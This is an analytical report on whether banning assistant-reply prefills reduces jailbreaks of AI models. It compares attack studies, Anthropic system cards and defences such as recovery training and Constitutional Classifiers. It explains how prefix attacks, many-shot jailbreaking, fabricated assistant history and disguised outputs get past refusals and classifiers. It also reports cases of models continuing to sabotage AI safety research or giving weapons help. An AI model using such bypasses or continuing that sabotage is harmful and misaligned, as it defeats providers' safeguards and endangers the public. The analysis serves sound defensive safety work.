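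How often a model complies depends heavily on the requests chosen, especially when there is no attack. When Struppek and colleagues sent DeepSeek-R1 plain requests 115 times each, it answered 83% of those in ClearHarm but only 22% of those in StrongREJECT, a broader benchmark that includes disinformation, hate and non-violent crime. Prefixes narrowed the gap, raising the rates to 99% and 90%. TrendAI's test used requests for the system prompt, which a model may refuse more or less often than requests for help with a weapon.

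Success also depends on the wording of the prefix. In the study by Struppek and colleagues, the most successful type worked on an average of 74% of requests across six large models, compared with 47% for one that named the task and 20% for a general promise to help. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis point out that none of their three models naturally began a reply with "Sure", even to harmless requests, which may have made this standard opening less effective. A test that uses only this opening can therefore make a model or a defence look stronger than it is. Adaptive attacks avoid much of this problem by changing the wording until something works, which raised the success rate on DeepSeek V3 from 57% to almost 100%.

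The number of attempts can matter even more. Llama-3.1-8B refused more than 93% of plain requests when Dotsinski and Eustratiadis tested it on AdvBench. Struppek and colleagues sent it each plain ClearHarm request 115 times, and it answered 93% of them at least once. The benchmarks and judges also differed, but repeated sampling explains some of the difference. In the ClearHarm test, the share of requests answered rose from 67% for the best group of five attempts to 93% for all 115.

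More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 1% of refusals as harmful, and its mistakes are independent. Over 115 attempts, the chance of at least one false success is

1 − 0.99¹¹⁵ ≈ 69%

A model that refused every time would then appear to have answered about two thirds of the requests. Struppek and colleagues' results for Qwen3-Next Thinking suggest that this did not happen in their tests, at least with ordinary refusals. Their two judges together found a harmful answer to only 0.6% of the plain requests, even after 115 attempts. Replies that begin to comply and then stop are harder to judge, so errors may be more common with a prefix.

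Studies also use different denominators. TrendAI divided successes by all attempts, so each failed prefix lowered the rate. Struppek and colleagues divided by requests and counted a request as answered if any attempt worked. TrendAI recorded 66 successes in 420 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, or 15.7%. If those attempts consisted of 30 requests with 14 variants each, the successes could have come from as few as five requests or from all 30, so the rate by request could be anywhere from 17% to 100%.

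The success rate per attempt measures the share of malicious traffic that gets through. The rate per request, which counts a request as successful if any attempt at it works, is closer to what a determined attacker can achieve, since they can discard the failures. However, it assumes that the attacker can recognise a good answer and that the provider doesn't suspend the account after repeated attempts.

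Judges also disagree widely. When Struppek and colleagues placed prefixes in the reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, one judge found that the model answered 40% of requests and the other found 84%. Only 25% of requests had an answer that both judges counted as a success. In the test by Li and colleagues, the static attack on Gemini 2.0 Flash had a success rate of 66% when measured by searching replies for listed phrases and 49% when measured by the judge model. On Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental, the phrase search gave the lower rate, 29% compared with 37% from the judge, so no simple correction converts one method's results into the other's.

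Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a success. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) asked its judge for one word, "refused" or "complied". *AdvPrefix* (2024) required an answer to comply and also to be complete, on topic, detailed and realistic. A reply that agrees to help but gives vague advice would count as a success in the first study but not the second.

Even an answer that passes a strict judge may not work. Struppek and colleagues did not check the harmful answers for accuracy, and most of their requests were for general information that takes little reasoning. They did measure how prefixes affect a model's abilities. GPT-OSS-120B normally solved 96% of a set of mathematics problems, but almost every type of prefix that replaced its reasoning lowered its score by between 10 and 54 percentage points. A prefix tailored to the model left its reasoning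 in place and lowered its score by only about 5 points. With most prefixes, the Qwen3-Next models' scores fell little or not at all.

The researchers also compared these answers with ones from copies of the same models whose parameters had been edited to remove refusals. GPT-5.2 judged which answer was clearer and more complete. It chose the prefix answer 87% of the time for GPT-OSS-120B, but the edited copy's answer 86% of the time for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 92% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. A successful prefix attack can therefore produce a noticeably worse answer than the model is able to give.

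### What the prefix adds

An ASR counts every harmful answer, including those the model would have given anyway. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* corrects for this by subtracting one rate from the other:

attack effect = P(comply | x, prefix) − P(comply | x)

Subtracting the rate of harmful answers without a prefix also removes some of the disagreement between judges. On GPT-OSS-120B with prefixes in its reasoning, one judge found harmful answers to 40% of requests and the other to 84%. Without a prefix, their rates were 8% and 47%, so the increase due to the prefixes was 32 points according to the first judge and 37 according to the second.

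How much a prefix helps depends on how many attempts the attacker makes. For Llama-3.1-8B on ClearHarm, the best type of prefix added 26 points over five attempts, but all the prefixes together added only 5 points over 115 attempts, because repeating the request without a prefix was already enough to get most of the answers. For Kimi-K2-Thinking, the gain was 84 points over five attempts and 91 over 115, because repeating the request without a prefix rarely worked.

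Neither study of models behind APIs tested the same requests without an attack. This omission probably matters little for the highest success rates that Li and colleagues reported. Even the small models tested by Dotsinski and Eustratiadis refused nearly all plain AdvBench requests, so compliance that would have occurred without an attack is unlikely to explain much of a rate near 100%. It could explain a larger share of the static prefix's 4% success rate on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

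The gap is more serious for TrendAI, because five of its seven non-zero rates are below 4%. If a model reveals its system prompt or writes a simple script in a few percent of cases without a prefix, the prefix may have added nothing. Rates are higher for Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the newest closed models for which either study obtained a figure.

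## What removal achieves and which routes stay open

If a provider rejects every request that ends with an assistant message, partial-turn attacks on its API stop working because the model never receives the unfinished reply. That is why TrendAI recorded no successes against Claude Opus 4.6. Rejecting these requests does not guarantee the two further effects that people who want the feature removed usually hope for, which are that attackers get fewer harmful answers by any method and that less harm occurs in the world as a result. Attackers may have another way past the same model's refusals, and those who don't may get the answer from a different model.

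Even the guaranteed effect covers only the models for which the provider has made the change. According to Anthropic's *API usage primer for Claude*, Claude 4.6 and later models reject prefixes, but the primer's example of prefilling uses Claude Sonnet 4.5, which still accepts them. Until Anthropic retires its older models, an attacker can use one of those instead. How much the attacker loses by doing so depends on the request. Most requests in the study by Struppek and colleagues were for general information that takes little reasoning, and an older model may answer those about as well as a new one. Someone who wants help with sophisticated malware loses more by using an older model.

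### What Anthropic has measured

Anthropic is the only company known to have tested both kinds of prefill on its models before and after withdrawing one kind. The results are in its system cards, its reports on the tests it ran on a model before release.

Anthropic's *System Card* (May 2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which both accepted prefixes. It reports that prefixes sometimes got harmful material out of the models in several evaluations. A dedicated internal test had found the weakness "quite serious" in an early snapshot, a version saved partway through training. Anthropic then applied what it called targeted mitigations, which left the weakness only slightly worse than in earlier models. It gave no success rates, but the episode shows that Anthropic could reduce the problem considerably while keeping the feature, which left less for a later ban to prevent.

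Anthropic also tested many-shot jailbreaking, which uses a long invented conversation in which the assistant appears to comply with one harmful request after another. In one evaluation, the model complied with about 25% of new requests for harmful advice. The rate was almost the same for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus. Many-shot jailbreaking needs only full-turn prefills, so a ban on unfinished replies would not have affected this result.

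Nine months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 announced that developers could no longer supply an incomplete response for the model to continue, and called the technique "a significant avenue for misuse in prior models". This is the strongest published statement in favour of removal, and it comes from a company that can see its own customers' traffic. But Anthropic gave no figure for the misuse. The statement appears among the findings of an assessment that relied mostly on tests, so "misuse" could mean what testers achieved, what customers did, or both. Nor does the card address how many of the harmful answers attackers could have obtained another way.

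In the same paragraph, Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.6 remained vulnerable to full-turn prefill, though less so than other models. The evidence comes from an automated audit in which a version of Claude Opus 4.5 without the usual refusals worked through about 770 scenarios three times each. This auditor could play the user, invent tools and their results, and write earlier replies in the name of the model under test. A model then scored each transcript on more than twenty measures. One of these, "full-turn prefill susceptibility", is how badly the tested model behaves after the auditor has inserted harmful replies under the tested model's name. Opus 4.6 did slightly better on it than Opus 4.5.

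An average score of this kind doesn't distinguish occasional serious failures from frequent trivial ones. Anthropic points out that a model which gives detailed help with chemical weapons a quarter of the time could score about the same as one which always helps to sabotage a friend's birthday party. A slight improvement might therefore mean that serious failures became rarer, or only that trivial ones became milder.

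The API change also affected how Anthropic scored the audit. The auditor could still use partial-turn prefills on Opus 4.6, because they helped a little in getting the model to describe itself. But Anthropic instructed the scoring model that behaviour following such a prefill was no longer an opportunity for real-world misuse and should not count towards many of the scores. This is sensible for estimating what customers can do with the product, but it makes models harder to compare, because the same harmful reply could count against Opus 4.5 and not against Opus 4.6. Any improvement in misuse scores may therefore be partly due to the API change rather than the model. Anthropic limited this distortion by telling the auditor to use fewer partial-turn prefills on every model.

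Anthropic kept tracking full-turn susceptibility in later models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company released only to selected partners in April 2026, describes improvements on essentially all safety measures, many of them large. However, external testers found a weakness when they gave the model an invented record of earlier work that already contained small steps to compromise AI safety research, and had it continue the work.

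| Model | Continued the attempt to compromise research |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 12% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% |

Anthropic said it was disappointed by this result but considered the weakness fairly narrow, because the model had become more resistant to prefills aimed at conventional misuse, such as help with weapons. The testers said that a real deployment might never produce such a record. Still, the result shows that a model can become more resistant to one kind of fabricated history while becoming less resistant to another, a change that would not be visible in a single susceptibility score.

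By May 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 described overall susceptibility to misuse as "very low relative to prior comparable models". It also reported that models still occasionally complied with extreme requests without an extensive jailbreak. In some simulated conversations, they gave substantial help to users who were trying to develop biological weapons. Even when a model rejects prefixes, attackers can therefore sometimes get harmful answers without a substitute for the prefix.

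Anthropic calls partial-turn prefill the "more powerful" technique in its system cards for Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. This fits the shallow-alignment account, because after a full-turn prefill the model can still refuse at the first token of its next reply. Full-turn prefill is therefore an imperfect substitute for the technique the ban removed.

### Fabricated history

Full-turn prefill remains possible because developers still supply the text of the model's earlier replies. One of Anthropic's example requests for Claude Opus 5, which rejects prefixes, includes an assistant message that greets the user. The developer wrote that greeting and could have written anything else.

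A small experiment from 2025 suggests that the assistant role itself makes a large difference to whether a model declines questions. Abhinav Pola, who posted it in the thread where Sanders made the proposal, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet questions from the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark that serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Pola put 100 invented exchanges before each question. The model declined 1.5% of the questions when Pola sent these exchanges as real user and assistant messages, and 100% when Pola marked the speakers with plain-text labels instead.

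The chat template probably explains this. Only the API can insert the special markers that open an assistant turn, so the model probably treats text between those markers as its own. Typed labels are part of the user's message, and Pola concluded that Anthropic had trained the model to resist them. An ordinary user of a chat app can only type labels, so this route is open mainly to people with API access, as prefixes were.

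Pola's result is a weak guide to the danger because it concerns one model, now old, and a correct answer to a multiple-choice question gives an attacker little practical help. Pola wrote that refusals "dropped significantly" with real roles but gave no rate for the questions on their own. Anthropic's 25% figure for many-shot jailbreaking is more relevant because it comes from requests for harmful advice.

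A provider could close this route by accepting only assistant messages that its own models produced. It might store each conversation on its servers, or cryptographically sign every reply and check the signature when the developer sends the reply back. Either method would stop developers from writing example answers, shortening old replies or continuing a conversation that began with another company's model.

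Anthropic has introduced a check of this kind for one part of the conversation. Its newer models reason before they answer, and the API returns this reasoning to the developer in encrypted "thinking blocks". The developer sends the blocks back with the next request so that the model can build on them. According to Anthropic's help-centre article *Preserved thinking*, the API now verifies that the system prompt, tools and messages before each block are the same as when the model produced it. If they have changed, the request fails, unless the developer has chosen to have the API drop the block and continue. The check applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1 and the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5 models, it applies only to accounts created since August 31, 2026.

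Anthropic says the check is meant to prevent distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. By changing the conversation before a thinking block, a customer could get Claude to decrypt and print its hidden reasoning, and then train another model on it. Anthropic also considers distillation a safety risk, because another company's distilled model may acquire Claude's capabilities without the safeguards Anthropic built against misuse such as cyberattacks and weapons development. It doesn't present the check as a defence against jailbreaks of Claude.

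The check would not be a strong defence against invented replies. It applies only to requests that include thinking blocks, and a conversation an attacker invents contains none. The API also accepts turns from other companies' models. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Preserved thinking*, says that such a turn goes at the end of the conversation as ordinary text or tool calls, and that Claude's earlier reasoning stays valid. An invented reply could take the same form. The check does stop a customer from rewriting the early part of a genuine conversation while keeping the reasoning that followed, which is what matters for distillation.

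### Schemas and forced tool calls

A developer can also fix part of a reply without writing any of it, by requiring the reply to have a certain form. Structured outputs do this with a schema. One common way to enforce a schema is to rule out, at each step, every token that would break it, and to share the probability among those that remain:

P_schema(v) = P(v) / Σᵤ P(u) if the schema allows token v, and 0 otherwise

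The sum runs over the tokens u that the schema allows at that position. Suppose a model has a 0.98 probability of starting its reply with "I", as in "I cannot", and a 0.001 probability of starting it with an opening brace. If the schema allows only an opening brace at the start, the brace's probability rises to 1.

An output schema, like a prefix, takes away the model's best opportunity to refuse. But a prefix can contain whole sentences of agreement, whereas a schema mostly fixes punctuation and field names. The model can still write a refusal in a free-text field, so a schema that allows less free text leaves less room to refuse.

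Forced tool use is even closer to a prefix. A tool is a function in the developer's program, such as a weather lookup, that the model can call by writing its name and inputs. The developer can let the model decide whether to call a tool, or require a call. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the API enforces this requirement by prefilling the assistant message, so the model can't write an explanation before the call, even if the developer asks for one.

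Claude Opus 5 accepts forced tool calls but rejects prefixes from developers. Anthropic therefore still uses partial-turn prefill for this model on its own servers, although customers can't. Developers choose the tool, its name and the fields the model has to fill in, but they don't write the inserted text directly.

On every model that accepts forced calls, a forced call also skips the model's reasoning. This may matter for safety, because Anthropic found in its audit of Opus 4.6 that turning off extended thinking made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Anthropic has not published how often forced calls get past a refusal, so the effectiveness of this route is unknown.

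Anthropic has since closed the forced tool use route on several models. *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists it among the features that now return an error, and the same restriction applies to Sonnet 5.5 and to versions 5.1 and 5.2 of Fable and Mythos. Developers can still describe in the prompt when the model should use a tool, and can still require any call to follow a schema, but the model now decides whether to make one.

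Anthropic gives no reason for restricting forced calls, and the pattern across models doesn't clearly show that the restriction is a second step in closing off prefixes for safety. Haiku 5.5 still accepts forced calls, and the models that reject them still support structured outputs, which also restrict how a reply can begin. The reason could also be technical, since developers can't turn off thinking on Opus 5.5 and a forced call would skip it. However, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* shows that the original Fable 5 accepted forced calls even though its thinking was always on, so always-on thinking doesn't by itself rule them out.

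### How much the remaining routes matter

Whether a ban lowers the overall jailbreak rate depends mostly on how well the other routes work. Suppose an attacker has three: a prefix that works with a probability of 0.60, and two others that work with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.20. These numbers are invented, and so is the assumption that the routes succeed or fail independently of one another. The chance that at least one of them works is

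1 − (1 − 0.60) × (1 − 0.30) × (1 − 0.20) ≈ 0.78

Without the prefix, it is

1 − (1 − 0.30) × (1 − 0.20) = 0.44

If the last route works with a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.20, the chance that at least one route works is about 0.99 with the prefix and 0.97 without it.

| Success rates of the routes | Any route works, prefix allowed | Any route works, prefix removed | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
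| 0.60 (prefix), 0.30, 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| 0.60 (prefix), 0.30, 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

The prefix is equally effective in both rows, but removing it achieves 16 times as much in the first. In general,

reduction = p_prefix × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × …

A ban makes a difference only when the prefix would have worked and every other route would have failed. In the second row, even a prefix that never failed would add less than 0.04. This quantifies the counterargument Sanders acknowledged.

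Routes are unlikely to be independent, because some requests are easier to get answered by any method. The overlap between routes can matter as much as their success rates. Suppose the prefix succeeds on 0.60 of requests and two other routes succeed on 0.30 and 0.20. A ban could lower the chance that any route succeeds by as little as 0.10, if the other two succeed on different requests and the prefix would have worked on all of them. It could lower it by as much as 0.60, if the other routes work only where the prefix fails. Readers can't tell these cases apart from a separate ASR for each attack, so studies would need to publish which requests each attack got answered.

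Attackers can also combine routes, which the formula ignores. In the tests by Li and colleagues, removing the fixed prefix would have cut the success rate of their prompt-rewriting attack from 73% to 38% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 74% to 64% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These results suggest that a ban can meaningfully reduce attack success even when the prefix does poorly alone, as it did on both models. The reduction would probably be smaller against a flexible attacker, who might replace the prefix with something else.

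For models that already reject prefixes, the evidence on other routes is mostly descriptive. Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6 found that the model reliably refused direct requests for help making illegal drugs, but occasionally answered equivalent requests phrased in more technical language. It would often write hateful posts when given a false reason for them. It was also less robust when it worked through a computer's graphical interface. In one such test, it put detailed instructions for making a chemical weapon into a spreadsheet.

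Anthropic did not publish success rates for these methods, and described several of the failures as rare or occasional. A low rate per attempt may not hold back a persistent attacker, however. If a route works 5% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that it works at least once in 50 attempts is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

The same model could therefore resemble the table's first row for someone who tries each route once and the second row for someone who keeps trying.

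### From fewer jailbreaks to less harm

Persistence has a cost if the provider is watching. Suppose that after each failed attempt there is a 10% chance that the provider suspends the attacker's account. If a route works with probability p on each attempt, the chance of getting an answer before a suspension is

p / [p + 0.1 × (1 − p)]

This comes to 94% for a route that works 60% of the time, 71% for one that works 20% of the time and 34% for one that works 5% of the time. Forcing attackers onto less reliable routes therefore helps more when a provider also detects repeated attempts. The benefit shrinks if attackers can easily open new accounts, and Anthropic reports that distillation campaigns use thousands of fake ones.

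The harm that a ban prevents also depends on what attackers do next. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 people have each obtained a harmful answer with a prefix. After the ban, 300 of them give up and 700 switch to another method, which works for 90% of them. That leaves 630 with an answer and 370 without. If half of the 370 then get much the same answer from an open-weight model, the ban has denied it to 185 people, although a provider that counted blocked prefixes would record 1,000 prevented successes.

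If prefixes are banned, the people with the least skill and patience are probably the most likely to give up. A prefix suits them because it takes one extra message and no technical knowledge beyond using an API. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis needed only three simple prefixes to get two of three open-weight models to answer most of their harmful requests. Writing a convincing false history or rewording a request many times takes more work. A ban could therefore deter many casual attackers but barely slow determined ones, and how much harm it prevents would depend on which group causes more.

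A ban changes nothing for the many people who use Claude through its website or app, because they could never set a prefix. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic describes a large sample of their conversations, all of which a user had rated or an automated system had flagged. Claude sometimes gave way gradually over a long conversation and did things it would otherwise have refused. This was far more common than producing unwanted material in the first few turns. The sample covers only website and app users, and API customers may behave differently, but it is evidence from real use of a problem that doesn't depend on reply prefixes.

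A ban may also add little protection against the most dangerous requests if other safeguards already cover them. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 4 was vulnerable to prefixes and many-shot jailbreaking, but argued that neither undermined its most important protections, because these included safeguards separate from the model. When Anthropic repeated a set of biology requests with those safeguards on, they blocked every harmful response. But the requests didn't use a jailbreak, so the test doesn't show how well the safeguards work against prefixes. If they work equally well, a ban mainly reduces less serious harms. If they sometimes fail, the model's refusals are a useful second barrier, and a ban makes them harder to bypass.

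### The missing comparison

Neither Anthropic's statement about past misuse nor the attack studies by Struppek, Li, TrendAI and their colleagues compare harm with and without the feature. Anthropic's cards show that one technique disappeared from its newer models and that resistance to another improved somewhat, but the models also changed in the same period.

A direct test of the jailbreak rate would use one model and two groups of attackers with the same skills, requests and amount of time. The API would accept prefixes from one group and reject them from the other, and both groups could use any other method. The difference in the number of requests answered would show how much prefixes add once attackers have had a chance to adapt. Experts would need to check the answers, since one that a judge model accepts may still be useless. The researchers should also record how long each success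 took, because a ban that only doubles the time could still deter some people.

Anthropic could automate this test fairly easily. Its auditor can still use partial-turn prefills on models that reject them from customers, so the company could run the same scenarios with and without that ability. It would have to count harmful replies that follow a prefix, though it told its scoring model to disregard such replies for many of the measures on Opus 4.6.

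Real-world harm is harder to measure. Anthropic withdrew prefixes when it introduced Opus 4.6, so a comparison of abuse before and after would combine the effects of the ban and the new model. Some attackers may also have stayed on older models that still accept prefixes. A gradual rollout can help with this kind of problem. Anthropic used one for its check on edited conversations, starting with new accounts because they had the highest concentration of distillation abuse, so new and existing accounts already differed before enforcement began.

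A better test would be to disable prefixes for a random half of the accounts using the same model and compare how often investigators confirm serious misuse in each half. Even then, the provider would see only its own traffic, so it could not distinguish attackers who gave up from those who moved to another company's model.

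## Defences that leave the feature in place

Another measure might prevent as much harm as withdrawing prefixes while letting developers keep the feature. A commenter in evhub's thread opposed Sanders's proposal partly for this reason, writing that it was not on the "cost-robustness pareto frontier", meaning that a provider could get the same protection while giving up less. The commenter didn't name an alternative, but candidates include training the model to recover from a bad opening, adding a classifier, and accepting only some prefixes.

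### Training the model to recover

The earliest of these defences follows directly from the shallow-alignment diagnosis. Qi and colleagues took a harmful answer h to a request x, kept its first k tokens and trained the model to refuse from that point, which raises

P(refusal | x, h₁, …, hₖ)

In the toy example, this amounts to a higher r, the chance of turning back at each token. After the training, the model's predictions differed from the base model's at later positions too. The trained model was also more resistant to prefixes, optimised strings added to the prompt, and repeated sampling under unusual settings.

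Those results date from 2024, and later tests found limits to this kind of training. Lyu and colleagues got past it more often by placing harmful text after a partial refusal. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) tried prefixes of up to 2,500 tokens and found that the training gave only shallow protection. A model may learn to recover only at the depths covered in its training.

Newer methods use the same idea as one component among several. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) mainly defends against abliteration, an edit to a published model's parameters that removes the direction associated with refusal. It also trains the model against prefixes, using a pool of 86 openings such as "Sure, here is". The pool includes formal and terse phrases, numbered steps, headings and the start of a code block. At every training step, each harmful request gets a random opening from the pool, and the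 model learns to follow it with the refusal it would have given without one.

The researchers tested the result with a separate set of openings. A classifier scored the model's compliance from 0 to 1. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average score under prefix attack was as follows:

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Harm score with a prefix |
|---|---|
| No added defence | 0.101 |
| INSEP without the prefix training | 0.062 |
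| Full INSEP | 0.022 |
| INSEP without its main anti-abliteration term | 0.010 |

The prefix training accounts for about half of the full method's improvement, and it worked at least as well without the main anti-abliteration term. The side effects were small. The model wrongly refused 6.4% of harmless requests that sound risky, up from 5.1%, and its score on a general knowledge test did not change.

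The same study shows why a provider has to test defences against prefix attacks specifically. ReFAT, an earlier defence that trains a model to keep refusing when someone removes a refusal direction, raised the harm score under prefix attack from 0.101 to 0.528. Another defence, LAT, had the lowest harm score, 0.002, but reduced the share of replies that answered the question directly from 99% to 83%.

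The prefixes in INSEP's own test were weak, since even the undefended model scored only 0.101. Struppek and colleagues found that prefixes tailored to the request or the model worked much better than general promises to help, which make up much of INSEP's training pool. Yang and colleagues tested their own defence on stronger prefixes. For each harmful request, the prefix was the first 500 tokens of a full answer written by a copy of Gemma 3 modified not to refuse. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* puts stronger prefixes into the training data, with 23 for every harmful request, based on the types that Struppek and colleagues identified.

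Coalson and Hong (2026) argue in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* that current models "fail open", meaning that an attack which suppresses one refusal mechanism disables refusal altogether. They find a direction in the model's hidden states that refusal depends on, remove it, and train the model to refuse without it. They then look for the direction the model now relies on, remove both, and train again. After several rounds, the model should have several independent ways to refuse.

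This worked well against six jailbreaks that change only the prompt, with an average ASR of 1.6%. It was less effective against prefixes, where the average ASR fell from 49.6% to 21.7% and was still between 83.5% and 87.5% on Llama3-8B after the training. One likely reason is that the training examples pair each harmful request with a refusal from the first token, so the model learns more ways to refuse but isn't trained to use them after it has apparently agreed to help.

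The wording of refusals may matter as well. *Alignment-Aware Model Adaptation via Feedback-Guided Optimization* (2026) tests a method for keeping a model safe while a developer fine-tunes it on data that includes some harmful examples. When the model learned refusals that fit the context, it had the lowest harm score of all the methods compared under prefix attack, at every prefix length. When it learned stock refusals, the protection weakened faster as the prefix grew. A stock phrase such as "I cannot help with that" may be a less natural continuation halfway through a harmful answer than at the start of a reply.

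### Stepping in during the reply

*Any-Depth Alignment* leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Models refuse most reliably at the start of a turn, so partway through a reply, the software inserts the marker that normally opens an assistant turn. The model then often refuses to continue, even after a long harmful prefix. A second version applies a linear probe to the hidden states at the inserted marker to decide whether the reply is harmful, without waiting for the model to write a refusal.

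The tests covered nine models and four benchmarks. Without the defence, refusal rates dropped quickly as prefixes grew longer. With the probe, they stayed at about 100% up to 2,500 tokens, the longest prefix length tested. The version without a probe depends on how well the model already refuses, because it only gives the model another chance to do so.

An outsider can approximate the insertion through an API by adding an assistant message after the prefix, which is how the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4. A provider could make the insertion itself on its own servers for every request that contains a prefix. It would probably want to run the check on a copy of the conversation, because a marker in the middle of a harmless JSON object could spoil the output.

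Another option that requires no training is to include examples in the prompt of replies that begin to comply and then refuse. These examples can stop prefix attacks, but they also make the model more likely to refuse harmless requests, and the model has to process the extra text with every request.

### How Constitutional Classifiers treat a prefix

All the defences above try to get the model to refuse, or to detect that it should. In early experiments, Anthropic's researchers fine-tuned models on successful attacks, but what the models learned didn't transfer reliably, for example from ordinary text to code. This led the researchers to build safety classifiers that work even when the model complies.

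*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. It starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifiers should block and allow. For chemical weapons, they should block help with purifying restricted chemicals but allow explanations of high-school chemistry. A language model writes requests and answers for each category, which are used to train two classifiers.

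The input classifier reads the whole conversation. It is instructed to check whether any user or assistant turn contains or requests prohibited information, "including any partial or truncated responses". A reply prefix is a partial response, so the classifier checks it along with the request, regardless of who wrote it. Anthropic also uses a reply prefix to get the verdict, starting the classifier's reply with "The dialog was" and leaving the classifier to complete it.

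The output classifier reads the reply as the model generates it. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and the system cuts off the reply at the first position t where

p(harmful | y₁, …, yₜ) > threshold

A prefix changes what the guarded model writes, but not the classifier's parameters or threshold. An attacker who avoids a refusal with "Sure, here is" gets a harmful answer in plain language, which should be among the easiest for a classifier to recognise. To get that answer past the classifier, the attacker also has to disguise it.

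It is less clear how much of the classifiers' training involved prefixes. Anthropic varied the training data by translating and paraphrasing it, changing the system prompt and applying known jailbreaking techniques, and had a model invent further attacks. The main description doesn't single out prefixes, and Anthropic withheld some details for security. The argument that the classifiers resist prefixes therefore rests mostly on which text they take as input.

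### Results of the first version

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most questions in a field. About 183 of them actively took part, trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Over more than 3,000 hours, they submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives.

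Sharma and colleagues then took a random tenth of the attackers' prompts and measured how much each layer of protection contributed.

| Protection | ASR |
|---|---|
| None (a model trained only to be helpful) | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The first rate is low because many attackers changed the meaning of the question so much that even a fully compliant model gave no useful answer. Still, refusal training blocked few of the attacks, and the classifiers blocked most of the rest. Prefixes work by defeating refusal training. If refusals add this little against skilled attackers, removing prefixes to protect them also adds little, at least on topics that the classifiers cover.

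The prototype was far too strict for customers, refusing about 44% of traffic on Claude's website. An improved version, built to block information on chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. In automated tests, it blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. In about 1.2% of attempts, the output classifier flagged the reply as harmful only after some harmful information had got through.

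The false refusals mostly affected people with legitimate technical questions. The improved classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general exam benchmark, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes.

### The 2025 exchange

In the thread where Sanders made the proposal, one participant, who wrote as "we" and apparently worked at Anthropic, gave a reason for keeping the feature: "we think Constitutional Classifiers are robust to prefill". This directly challenges Sanders's premise that removal is needed.

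Pola, in *Abhinav Pola's Shortform*, doubted the evidence for this kind of defence. Pola pointed out that Anthropic's public test of a guarded model seemed to allow attackers only one prefilled turn, whereas real attackers typically supply hundreds. Pola expected defences against such attacks to improve, but wasn't convinced that the test had collected a representative sample of the attacks or that it justified the risk of allowing prefills.

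Sanders's ban would still allow invented turns, so Pola's objection is more a reason to test the classifiers harder than to adopt the ban. The earlier contest partly answers the objection. Many-shot jailbreaking works on models without classifiers, but it was absent from the successful attacks that Sharma and colleagues examined, as we would expect with an input classifier that reads every turn. The main results don't give a separate success rate for either kind of prefix, so the claim in the thread is plausible but has not been tested directly.

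### The newer classifiers

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report two weaknesses in the earlier design. Attackers could scatter pieces of a harmful request through a harmless-looking text, making it harder for the input classifier to detect. They could also have the model answer in code words or riddles, which look harmless to an output classifier that checks the answer without the question. Disguises like these also reduce the model's performance. Two attacks that scattered the request and disguised the output lowered Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. An attacker who uses a plain prefix and faces no classifier can often avoid that loss.

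Anthropic's solution was an exchange classifier, which judges the reply together with the conversation that led to it. This made the system more robust but also half as expensive again, so the researchers looked for savings. In the final design, a linear probe monitors the hidden states that Claude computes anyway. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system combines their scores:

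final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

A prefix would probably have difficulty fooling the probe, even though the probe reads the guarded model's own hidden states, which the prefix affects. Kwon found that the signal of harm survives a successful prefix, as did Yang and colleagues.

Attackers tried to get each system to answer eight questions about weapons. The table gives the number of "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of the questions.

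| System | Vulnerabilities | Attempts | Relative compute cost | Customer requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is clear. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* puts the extra compute for the final system at about 1%. The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are so small. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If they occur independently, the chance of finding one or none is

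e⁻³·⁷ × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 12%

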